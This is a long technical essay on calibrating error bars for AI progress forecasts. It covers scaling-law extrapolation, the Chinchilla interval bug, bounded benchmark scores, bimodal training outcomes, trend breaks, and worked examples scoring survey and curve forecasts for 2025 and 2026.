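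Theory could help by fixing the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that at the best balance of model size and data, excess loss always falls as C^(−1/6), and only the coefficients vary between model families. If they are right, the slope error disappears and the pilots determine the floor much more precisely. But a wrong exponent is as harmful as a wrong floor. Fitting a curve with an exponent of 1/6 to the example's nine losses gives a floor of 1.67 and a forecast of 1.76 at 10^25, which is about 0.25 nats too high. The error would be detectable in this case, because the curve misses the pilot losses by up to 0.05 nats. Liu and Gore call their idea a hypothesis that needs more verification, so it seems too early to narrow an error bar on that basis.

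### The Chinchilla intervals

Even the part of the uncertainty that a fit should capture can go missing, as it did in the best-known scaling study. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models to find out how to divide compute between model size and data. From the fitted Chinchilla law they calculated an exponent

a = β/(α + β)

which gives the growth of the best model size as N ∝ C^a. They reported an interval for a from 0.454 to 0.455.

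Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a figure and refitted the law to 4,000 bootstrap samples. Their standard error for a was 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as the published one. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as 0.001 would need 2,500 times as many runs, about 600,000 in total. Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. (Without rounding the ratio up to 50, the total is nearer 500,000, which makes no difference to the argument.)

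One of the original study's lead authors later explained the cause. The fitting code averaged the loss function over the runs instead of summing it, which made its values so small that the optimizer stopped early. It also stopped early on every bootstrap sample, so the parameters hardly moved from their starting values and the spread between samples was close to zero.

In a reanalysis two years later, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) recovered 115 runs from the drawing instructions of another figure, which removes most of the imprecision of reading values off a plot. Their interval for a was about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width, and centred near 0.50. They reproduced the narrow interval by starting each bootstrap refit from the parameters of the original fit instead of fitting from scratch.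 The starting point should matter little if the optimizer runs to convergence, so this is probably the same failure.

The early stopping also affected the point forecasts. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.92 nats and the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues predicts 1.97. With a thousand times as much compute, split equally between model size and data, the predictions are 1.77 and 1.86. The gap grows from 0.05 to 0.09 nats, although both fits describe the same experiment.

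A forecaster can catch this kind of error with little computation by simulating many datasets from the fitted curve with known noise, running the whole fitting procedure on each, and checking that the spread of the results matches the reported standard error. The corrected interval still assumes that the Chinchilla law holds. That may be a fair assumption for these runs, since Videau and colleagues found that the original Chinchilla measurements were much closer to the additive law than their own grid was. On Farseer, the two laws' estimates of the best ratio of data to model size differed by a factor of about ten only one order of magnitude beyond the data.

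### Whether noise stays constant on a log scale

The nine-run example also assumes that noise is the same percentage of excess loss at every scale. The most direct evidence on this is from Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn's *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). They trained 150 small networks at each of several training-set sizes, changing only the random initial weights. The tasks were recognizing handwritten digits, classifying photographs, and estimating the energy of particles in a physics detector. The mean test loss and its standard deviation both fell as power laws, with nearly the same exponent once the training set was large enough, so their ratio, and therefore the noise on a log scale, became roughly constant.

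This only partly supports the assumption. The networks had layers 30 neurons wide, and each training step used the whole training set, so data order had no effect, although it does in language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained a 300-million-parameter model five times for each source of randomness and found a standard deviation of 0.0076 nats from varying only the initial weights, 0.0072 from varying only the data order and 0.0082 from varying both.

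Elsharkawy and colleagues also fitted the mean loss with a power law that had no floor. Without a floor, total loss and excess loss are the same, so the result can't show which of them the noise follows in a language model. The error bar depends on which one it is. Suppose the noise is 0.0127 nats at 10^20, or 1% of the excess loss there, and consider three ways it could change with compute.

| Noise stays constant as | Width at 10^25 (% of excess loss) | Width at 10^25 (nats) |
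|---|---|---|
| A share of excess loss | 1.67 | 0.0081 |
| A share of total loss | 2.26 | 0.0109 |
| A number of nats | 3.09 | 0.0150 |

The worst case nearly doubles the width. Ignoring this has a smaller effect than leaving out the uncertainty in the floor, but it is enough to make an otherwise calibrated interval overconfident.

Measurements on larger models don't settle which row is right. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) retrained eight translation models of different depths with four seeds each, and the average standard deviation of the final loss was between 0.002 and 0.006 on every test set. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) found variation of up to 2% of the loss and expected less on larger datasets. In a simulation, noise of 2% gave the fitted exponent a standard deviation of 0.02, which is large compared with many of the exponents people extrapolate. These studies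 differ in task, model and training method, so we can learn little about the effect of scale by comparing them. A developer can find out more by repeating a small, a medium and a large pilot with several seeds. Five seeds at each size would reveal only a large change, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is itself uncertain by about a third.

Repeated seeds also can't detect poor tuning, which biases the loss upward. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. No scaling law was visible with four settings tried at each size, and getting an accurate one took 256. A developer who tries equally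 few settings at every size will therefore tend to get losses that are too high for the small models, which makes the fitted line too steep. In the nine-run example, an excess loss 1% too high at 10^18 lowers the forecast at 10^25 by 0.56%. Repeating that pilot with the same settings and new seeds would give nearly the same wrong forecast each time.

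## Where a Gaussian shape fails and what can replace it

The error bars so far all assume that outcomes follow a symmetric bell curve centred on the point forecast. Outcomes in AI forecasting often don't, and then even a well-fitted width is little use.

### Scores that cannot pass 100%

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. The backtest error for their forecasting approach was 9.5 percentage points. A Gaussian with that width puts 9% of its probability above 100%, and its 90% interval runs from 71% to 103%. This problem arises whenever the point forecast is within about two widths of either end of the scale.

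The usual remedy is to place the Gaussian on the logit scale, where a score p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. This fits Pimpale and colleagues' method because its S-curves are straight lines on that scale.

1. The forecast of 0.87 becomes ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90.
2. Near 0.87, one unit of logit corresponds to p(1 − p) = 0.113 in score, so a width of 0.095 becomes 0.095/0.113 = 0.84.
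3. The 90% interval is 1.90 ± 1.645 × 0.84, or 0.52 to 3.28.
4. Converted back to scores, it runs from 63% to 96%.

The median stays at 87%, but the mean falls to 84% because there is more room below the forecast than above it.

Step 2 assumes that errors near a score of 87% are typically 9.5 points, but the backtest pooled errors from other benchmarks and other parts of the scale. If those errors had all come from scores near 50%, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, the logit width would be 0.38 and the interval would be 78% to 93%. It is better to convert every past forecast and outcome to logits before subtracting them, then fit ACCRUE to the differences.

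The logit scale magnifies noise in scores near 0 and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%, and a score of exactly 0 or 100% has no finite logit. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. A benchmark's true limits may also differ from 0 and 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, and that guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. In such cases, the forecaster should use ln((p − floor)/(ceiling − p)). The assumed ceiling matters a good deal. If only 95% of the SWE-bench problems were solvable, the four steps would give an interval from 53% to 94%.

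### Records set by the best of many attempts

Many capability forecasts are about the best score anyone has achieved, which is the maximum of many attempts. If each of n independent attempts has cumulative distribution F, the chance that all of them fall below x is F(x)^n. The following table assumes Gaussian attempts and gives the record in standard deviations above the average attempt.

| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
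|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.64 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.50 | 2.57 |
| 100 | 1.89 | 2.46 | 3.28 |

With 100 attempts, the upper side of the interval is 43% longer than the lower side. The shift in the median matters more, since going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the median record by almost one standard deviation even though the agents are no better on average. The effect is probably smaller in practice because real attempts share models and techniques. A forecaster should still suspect this effect if errors are mostly positive and are largest when many teams submit results.

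Scores can differ a lot even with the same model. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The best public scaffold using that model got 62.2%. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for simple scaffolds and 87% for the best ones. A forecaster can't use errors from one kind of forecast to set the width of the error bars on the other.

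A record also can't fall unless someone rescores the benchmark. The logit distribution above puts almost 5% of its probability on scores below 62.2%, a score an agent had already reached. Removing that part and rescaling the rest raises the lower end of the 90% interval from 63% to 69%.

The way forecasters collect errors can hide the opposite risk, that progress stalls. Pimpale and colleagues measured errors only on models that set a record. They ignored test periods without a new record, which are when a rising forecast is most likely to have been too high. A fairer backtest would compare the forecast with the standing record on fixed dates, whether or not anyone had recently broken it.

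### Training runs that split into two groups

Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, which hides how much the result depends on the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds at each size, then tested them on longer problems than they had trained on. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer problems and one that hadn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, while the most common accuracy jumped. A scaling curve could therefore show steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seed.

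They found a similar split in language models. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would be expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With 10% MMLU data, some of the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they had not relearned the answer format. The others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model relearned the format consistently.

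Measuring loss on the answers instead of accuracy didn't remove the split, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The training loss, however, had one smooth, nearly symmetric peak. A Gaussian may therefore suit a forecast of a model's training loss but not of its benchmark score.

Scaling up can also split models' scores into separate groups. On a test of English grammar, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. No error-bar width estimated from the three-layer models would have covered both groups.

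Suppose 60% of runs succeed and score about 80%, the rest score about 5%, and the standard deviation within each group is 2 points. The overall mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 37 points. The Gaussian's 50% interval, from 25% to 75%, contains almost no outcomes, while its 90% interval extends past both ends of the scale and contains all of them. This pattern on a reliability diagram is a sign of two groups. The CRPS shows the problem less clearly, because the Gaussian's expected score is only 18% worse than the true distribution's.

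Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting the probability of success and the performance of successful runs separately. If q is the probability of success, the predictive distribution becomes

F(x) = (1 − q)·F_fail(x) + q·F_success(x)

ACCRUE's cost function could in principle train such a mixture, because the CRPS of a Gaussian mixture has a closed form and RS needs only a cumulative distribution. Getting enough seeds is difficult, however. With five seeds, an estimate of a q of 0.6 would have a standard error of 0.22. If each run has a 10% chance of failing, all five seeds will succeed 59% of the time and show no sign of a second group.

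The evidence comes from small or partly reinitialized models, and in most experiments success became more common with scale. I expect such splits to matter most for skills a model can only just learn.

### Breaks in the trend

A trend may also change its slope or direction beyond the data. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or had no trend.

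A task that scales smoothly in one study may not do so in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and highlighted three whose trends differed. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction with scale in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other, even though both studies used models trained on the same text corpus. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

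*Small-Scale Experiments* reviews ways to reduce the problem. Better metrics remove some irregularities but not all. Predicting benchmark performance from pretraining loss works much better if the pretraining data stay the same. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaced fixed curves with a network trained to extrapolate from earlier accuracies and token-level losses. Its mean absolute error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. Such a network can still fail on a kind of break that its training data don't contain.

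An apparent break can also come from the choice of scale. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The best result was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% less than eight months later (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*) and reports a score of 41.3% for it (results table in *Claude Fable 5.2*).

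| Model | Projects completed | Gain over previous row (points) | Logit | Gain over previous row (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | 2.5% | – | −3.66 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 1.7 | −3.13 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 4.1 | −2.40 | 0.73 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 7.5 | −1.67 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 5.5 | −1.31 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 20.0 | −0.35 | 0.96 |

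The last gain is 2.7 times the largest earlier one in percentage points, but only 1.3 times in logits. A straight line through the launch result and Fable 5 gives a November 2026 forecast of 23% if drawn in percentage points and 36% if drawn in logits, assuming the two results are eight months apart. If they are seven months apart, the forecasts are 26% and 46%. The result of 41.3% would be far from the percentage-point forecasts but not unusually far from the logit forecasts.

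This calculation benefits from hindsight, and a forecaster in early 2026 would have had much less data. The published rates are all consistent with a test of 240 projects, so the rise from 2.5% to 4.2% would mean going from six projects to ten. In logits, that is a gain of 0.53 with a standard error of about 0.5, if the two results are independent, so the early data were compatible with either no progress or very rapid progress.

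The measurement changed too. The Center for AI Safety tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together, using stronger scaffolds and adding a second agent that criticized the work before submission. It allowed $50 per project by default and $150 for Fable 5. These changes may account for some of the gain, but the published results don't separate their effect from that of the models.

The center's attempt to automate the grading shows how calibration on older models can fail. It built an AI judge and tuned one threshold so that the average pass rate for four older models matched the human graders' 3.3%. The judge then passed far too many of the newer models' projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. A width ACCRUE fits to errors from older models could fail on newer models for the same reason.

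The evidence of a real break is better on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which has no upper limit. They fitted two straight lines to the frontier and found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. A single-line forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the next year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October was a reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length before answering.

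Monitoring for breaks helps only a little. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. But it raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If a real doubling had a 10% chance of occurring in a given period, and the method never missed one, only 23% of alarms would be genuine.

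A forecast can include the possibility of a break. With the slope of 0.352 units a year and an error of 0.10 units for a forecast one year ahead, the 90% interval for the gain is 0.19 to 0.52 units if no break is allowed for. If there is a 20% chance that the slope immediately changes to 0.689, the interval becomes 0.20 to 0.76. Almost all of the change is at the upper end, because the break would make the gain larger. ACCRUE can't estimate the 20% chance from a record of errors that contains no breaks, so that number has to come from longer histories or the forecaster's judgement.

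### A forecast centred in the wrong place

A biased forecast can have intervals that contain about the right share of outcomes. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of s, and outcomes are on average s above the forecast. A symmetric Gaussian as wide as the root-mean-square error would have a width of 1.41s, and its 90% intervals would contain 91% of outcomes. But nearly all the misses would be above the interval, and 84% of outcomes would be above the point forecast. The expected CRPS would be 43% worse than that of a forecast with the right centre and width.

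Counting the signs of the errors reveals the problem sooner than checking coverage. If forecasts are unbiased and errors are independent, nine or more of ten errors will have the same sign only about 2% of the time. When several errors come from the same fitted curve, the count should use separate curves or cutoffs.

The simplest correction is to subtract the average past error. With n independent errors, this adds s²/n to the expected squared error and removes the square of the bias, so it helps if the bias is larger than s/√n. With four errors, the bias has to exceed half of s.

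Bias from a wrong curve usually grows with extrapolation distance. For the made-up model family, the curve fitted without a loss floor was off by 0.109 nats at 1.5 orders of magnitude and by 0.224 nats at two. Correcting the longer forecast by 0.109 nats would remove less than half its error. Forecasters should therefore try a better curve first and correct for the average error only if the bias is stable.

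### The skewed version of ACCRUE

In April 2026, Bandy and colleagues extended ACCRUE to two asymmetric shapes. The two-piece Gaussian joins halves of two Gaussians at the point forecast, with a width σ₁ below it and σ₂ above. Its density at an error ε is

√(2/π)/(σ₁ + σ₂) · exp(−ε²/(2σ₁²)) for ε ≤ 0
√(2/π)/(σ₁ + σ₂) · exp(−ε²/(2σ₂²)) for ε > 0

The probability that the outcome exceeds the forecast is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂). If σ₂ is twice σ₁, two-thirds of outcomes should exceed the forecast. The forecast is still the most likely value, but it is no longer the median or the mean.

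The asymmetric Laplace distribution joins two exponential curves instead:

λ/(κ + 1/κ) · exp(λε/κ) for ε ≤ 0
λ/(κ + 1/κ) · exp(−λκε) for ε > 0

In the asymmetric Laplace distribution, λ sets the scale and κ sets the asymmetry, with κ below 1 giving a longer upper tail. Its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. When a symmetric Laplace distribution and a Gaussian have the same 50% interval, the Laplace distribution's 95% interval is 49% wider.

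Two of the paper's formulas need correcting before they are implemented. The Laplace density has κ + 1/λ where it needs κ + 1/κ to integrate to 1. The paper defines the cumulative distribution used in the two-piece Gaussian's CRPS as ½(1 + erf(x)), but the correct expression is ½(1 + erf(x/√2)).

Dividing an error by a single width no longer standardizes it, so Bandy and colleagues convert each error to u, its percentile in its own predictive distribution. Calibrated forecasts produce values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the values sorted from lowest to highest, the new reliability score is

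RS = ∫₀¹ [u − C(u)]² du = 1/3 − u_N + (1/N)·Σ u_i² + (1/N²)·Σ i²·(u_{i+1} − u_i)

where C(u) is the share of values at or below u, and the last sum runs from 1 to N − 1. For the four errors in the earlier hand-worked example, the percentiles are 0.159, 0.309, 0.691 and 0.841, and RS is 0.0080. The lowest possible value for four errors is 1/(12N²), or 0.0052.

The new score works for any shape with a known cumulative distribution, but unlike the old RS, it does not make up for the CRPS's mild penalty on overconfidence. Halving correct Gaussian widths raises the new large-sample RS by exactly as much as doubling them, 0.013. The combined cost therefore again penalises error bars that are too narrow less than ones that are too wide, so a forecaster worried about overconfidence would need another safeguard, such as checking the log score.

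The search for β keeps the fit with the smallest √(CRPS² + RS²) on the training data, so changing the unit can change which fit it selects. Suppose one fit to benchmark errors has a CRPS of 0.053 and an RS of 0.020, while another has 0.054 and 0.010. With benchmark scores as fractions, the second fit is selected because its combined value is 0.0549, compared with 0.0567 for the first. With benchmark scores in percentage points, the CRPS values become 5.3 and 5.4 while RS stays the same. RS then has almost no effect, and the first fit is selected. Dividing the errors by their standard deviation first avoids this problem too. Comparing the fits on validation data would also reduce the risk of selecting one that fits noise in the training data.

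Bandy and colleagues tested the method on six synthetic problems, three for each shape. In each problem, the distribution's two parameters varied with one input, either both along straight lines, both in waves, or one of each. For each problem, they trained 100 networks, each with its own set of 10,000 simulated errors split into training, validation and test data. The networks recovered the trends in both parameters, though the straight lines were easier to recover than the waves. For the network with the median test loss, the 50% intervals almost matched the true ones, and the 95% intervals differed slightly more. Bandy and colleagues suggest this is because the networks had less data to learn from in the tails.

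They also tested both shapes on errors from a gamma distribution, which neither can reproduce. The errors were all negative and mostly small, with a long tail of large ones. The 50% intervals still matched closely, but the 95% intervals tended to be too narrow.

A fit that is good in the middle can be poor in the tails, where the outcomes that matter most for safety may lie. For example, a gamma distribution with shape 0.5 and rate 1 has a median of 0.23 and a 95th percentile of 1.92. With the same median, an exponential distribution has its 95th percentile at 0.98, and a half-Gaussian has it at 0.66. The networks weren't fitted to the median alone, so their intervals need not be this far off.

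Bandy and colleagues preferred the asymmetric Laplace distribution to the two-piece Gaussian for these errors because its test loss was slightly lower, 0.215 against 0.219. But if the search chose a different β for each shape, the two losses weight accuracy and calibration differently and aren't directly comparable. Comparing the shapes on a shared measure, such as the log score, would be safer.

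### Which failures skew repairs

A skewed distribution handles a stable bias well. In the example where outcomes average one s above the forecast, the true 90% interval runs from −0.6s to 2.6s relative to the point forecast. The symmetric Gaussian gives −2.3s to 2.3s. A two-piece Gaussian with the true mean error and the true share of errors below zero gives −0.3s to 2.9s, which contains 87% of outcomes and is 31% shorter than the symmetric interval. A two-piece Gaussian can also account for the asymmetry of best-of-many records, provided the number of attempts stays similar.

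Forecast dates are another good use for an asymmetric distribution. To find when a trend will reach a threshold, the forecaster divides the remaining distance by the estimated slope. If the true slope is lower than the estimate, the date moves later by more than it would move earlier if the true slope were higher by the same amount. In Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of when agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the 95% interval extended five months before the central date and 18 months after it. For expert-level performance on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench, it extended 16 months before and 77 months after. However, the error in a forecast date isn't known until the threshold is reached, so a fit that ignores unreached thresholds will make the late tail too short.

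For bounded scores, a skewed Gaussian works less well than a Gaussian on the logit scale. A two-piece Gaussian with its peak at 87% can reproduce the interval from 63% to 96% if its widths are 13.6 points below the peak and 6.6 above. But it still puts 1.6% of its probability above 100%, and its median drops to about 82%. The logit version avoids both problems and needs only one width.

Each of the new shapes has a single peak, so neither can represent two groups of training runs. They also cannot account for a break that differs from anything in the record. If progress has only ever sped up, for example, the fitted distribution will have a long upper tail and give very little probability to a slowdown.

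The forecaster also has to estimate the second width from the same short record. With 20 independent errors and no true skew, the share of positive errors will usually fall between 28% and 72%. A forecaster who judged the skew from that share alone could, by chance, make one side of the error bar 2.6 times as wide as the other.

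## A worked run on forecasts made for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024 on where AI would stand a year later. The research group Epoch AI has compared their median forecasts with what happened. On four of the questions, respondents forecast the best score on a benchmark as a percentage, so there are four real forecast errors on a common scale. These are enough to work through every step of the method, but too few to make the result trustworthy.

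These point forecasts are survey medians, not values from a fitted curve, so an error-bar width learned from their errors applies to this survey's medians but not to scaling-law extrapolations.

### The four errors

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has professional cybersecurity competition tasks, OSWorld has 361 simple computer-use tasks, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems.

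| Benchmark | Median forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88 | 80.9 | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 62 | 82 | +20.0 |
| OSWorld | 60 | 72.6 | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 40 | 40.7 | +0.7 |

The tiny FrontierMath error is partly due to luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the leaderboard forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI found that the earlier group's median was about 30% below the outcome and the later group's about 10% above it. The median of the two groups combined was almost exactly right.

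Two of the outcomes are also less certain than they look. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld and later revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. The Cybench outcome is 32 of 39 tasks because Anthropic reimplemented only 39 of the benchmark's 40, as Cotra notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

The survey's fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, sets open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a strong human solution, so scores are not percentages. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. Dividing both by 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest achievable score, would give an error of 1.6 percentage points. But that estimate is for all seven problems and the outcome covers only five, so the fit below leaves RE-Bench out.

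### One width for all four

The simplest model gives every forecast the same σ. Averaging the derivative of the Gaussian CRPS over the errors and setting it to zero gives the condition

mean of exp(−ε²/(2σ²)) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707

There is no formula for σ, but trial and error finds it quickly. At σ = 13.3 the four exponentials are 0.867, 0.323, 0.638 and 0.999, which average 0.707. The log score is lowest at the root-mean-square error, 12.3 points.

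With σ = 13.3, the mean CRPS is 7.1 points. Without error bars, the medians score 10.1 points, which is their mean absolute error. The next table gives the score for each benchmark and the width that the errors on the other three would have given.

| Benchmark | CRPS at σ = 13.3 | Width fitted to the other three | Error in those widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.6 | 15.1 | −0.5 |
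| Cybench | 13.3 | 9.1 | +2.2 |
| OSWorld | 7.5 | 12.4 | +1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 3.1 | 16.3 | 0.0 |

A forecaster who had only the other three errors would have put a 90% interval of 47% to 77% around the Cybench median, and the outcome of 82% would have fallen outside it. Epoch AI, which read the few dozen written rationales, suggests two reasons for the miss. Some respondents talked about how hard the benchmark was instead of extrapolating its trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores that would suggest dangerous hacking ability. Neither reason has much to do with random noise, and a forecaster can't tell from four errors how often something similar will happen.

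The fitted width is also sensitive to small changes in the data. It would have been 10.8 points with the original OSWorld outcome, so revising that one number widened every error bar by almost a quarter. If the four errors were independent and Gaussian, a 95% confidence interval for the true width would run from 7 to 35 points. An interval based on the root-mean-square error would then need a half-width of 26 points to contain 90% of new outcomes, rather than the 20 points obtained by treating 12.3 as the known width.

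Some respondents also gave their own 80% intervals, which allow a rough comparison. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of 684 intervals contained the outcome. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because all the intervals for a benchmark are checked against the same outcome, so there are only five outcomes. The share ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. (The 86% for OSWorld may predate the revision.) For the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, which only 58% of intervals contained. Respondents judged their uncertainty reasonably well on benchmarks but were overconfident about revenue, which is a good reason not to use an interval width from one kind of question for another.

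### Adding the reliability score

For these errors CRPSmin is 0.595 × 10.1 = 6.01 points and RSmin is again 0.414, so the original rule gives β = 0.414/(6.01 + 0.414) = 0.064. β was 0.969 in the earlier example because those errors were a few hundredths of a nat, while these are several percentage points.

| What the forecaster minimizes | Width (points) | Mean CRPS | RS | Half-width of 90% interval |
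|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 12.3 | 7.14 | 0.075 | 20 |
| CRPS | 13.3 | 7.13 | 0.069 | 22 |
| CRPS and RS combined | 15.0 | 7.16 | 0.063 | 25 |
| RS | 18.1 | 7.35 | 0.060 | 30 |

Adding RS widens the error bar by 13%, but it's hard to say whether this is an improvement. With four errors, correct widths would give an average RS of 0.100. The RS of 0.069 at σ = 13.3 is therefore no sign of miscalibration, and lowering it to 0.063 may just be fitting noise.

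The error bars widen because three of the four errors are positive. At σ = 13.3, OSWorld, the third of the four sorted errors, lands at the 83rd percentile of its forecast. RS would be lowest with that error at the 62.5th percentile, and a wider Gaussian moves it closer to that value. The errors average +6.6 points, but the standard error is about 6, so the average is too uncertain to justify raising the point forecasts instead.

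If β were fixed at 0.5, the fitted width would again depend on the unit. It would be 13.5 points for scores written as percentages and 16.9 points for the same scores written as fractions.

### No input to learn from

All four forecasts were made about a year ahead, so these data can't show how the width changes with extrapolation distance. Any function that equals 13.3 points at twelve months fits them equally well, whether it grows, shrinks or stays flat after that.

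Other inputs do vary, but a fit to four points can still go badly wrong. Suppose the forecaster expects bigger misses when the survey predicted a bigger gain. The survey predicted gains of 33 points for SWE-bench Verified, 27 for Cybench, 35.5 for OSWorld and 38 for FrontierMath, measured from the scores it originally listed. A straight line fitted to the absolute errors against these gains slopes steeply downwards, with a correlation of −0.86, and reaches zero at a predicted gain of 40 points. The error bar would therefore narrow as the predicted gain grew, the opposite of what the forecaster expected.

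Measured from the scores after o3, the gains become 16.3 points for SWE-bench Verified and 16 for FrontierMath, while the other two stay the same. The correlation is then +0.68 and the line slopes upwards. The same forecasts and outcomes support either conclusion, depending on which week's baseline the forecaster uses.

### A curve-based forecast of the same scores

Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026 provide a small test of the method on real extrapolations. Their backtest width of 9.5 points came from errors made before the outcomes existed, unlike the survey's width of 13.3 points.

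They forecast 87% for the best SWE-bench Verified agents, and the outcome was 80.9%. The absolute error is 6.1 points, and the CRPS with σ = 9.5 is 3.7. For Cybench, they forecast 66% from the best public scaffolds. The outcome measure is roughly comparable to the one they forecast because it is also a best reported score, though on 39 tasks. In the next table, the error bars around the survey medians have the same width as those around these forecasts, so any difference comes from the point forecasts.

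| Forecast | Value (%) | Outcome (%) | Absolute error | CRPS at σ = 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, curve | 87 | 80.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, survey | 88 | 80.9 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Cybench, curve | 66 | 82 | 16.0 | 11.0 |
| Cybench, survey | 62 | 82 | 20.0 | 14.8 |

The curve did slightly better than the survey on both benchmarks, perhaps partly because Pimpale and colleagues published after many respondents had answered. The survey and the curve erred in the same direction on each benchmark, so they probably missed for overlapping reasons. The curve's 90% interval for Cybench ended at 81.6%, just below the outcome, which would have fallen inside the interval with one fewer solved task.

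One hit and one narrow miss give no reason to change the 9.5. The two errors have a root-mean-square of 12.1 points, which is well within what chance would produce if 9.5 were right.

On RE-Bench, the survey did better this time, missing by only 0.03. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 0.73 for January 2026, and the outcome was 1.13. They had warned that their RE-Bench forecast might be too low, because METR had put little effort into getting the best performance out of the models. Their central date for reaching a score of 1 was December 2026, but models passed that score about a year earlier. The earlier date was still inside their very wide 95% interval, which began in August 2025.

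### Forecasts for 2026

The survey's organisers ran it again for 2026 but don't appear to have published the medians yet, so the forecasts below come from other people. Each is for the best score by the end of 2026.

Cotra's January forecast on Planned Obsolescence comes closest to a curve fit. Cotra started from Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines 37 benchmarks. The top model stood at 154 and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra forecast 169. A score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the original three tiers of FrontierMath, but Cotra lowered this to "maybe 80%" because progress would probably slow near the top.

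Two more forecasts come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd made them as a member of the forecasting panel LEAP, after joining in August 2025. The panel's median expert forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming problems.

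| Forecast for end of 2026 | Value (%) | 90% interval with σ = 13.3 | Result so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Cotra | 80 | 58 to 102 | 94 |
| FrontierMath, Todd | 32 | 10 to 54 | 94 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd | 23 | 1 to 45 | 53 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, expert median | 14 | −8 to 36 | 33 or 53 |

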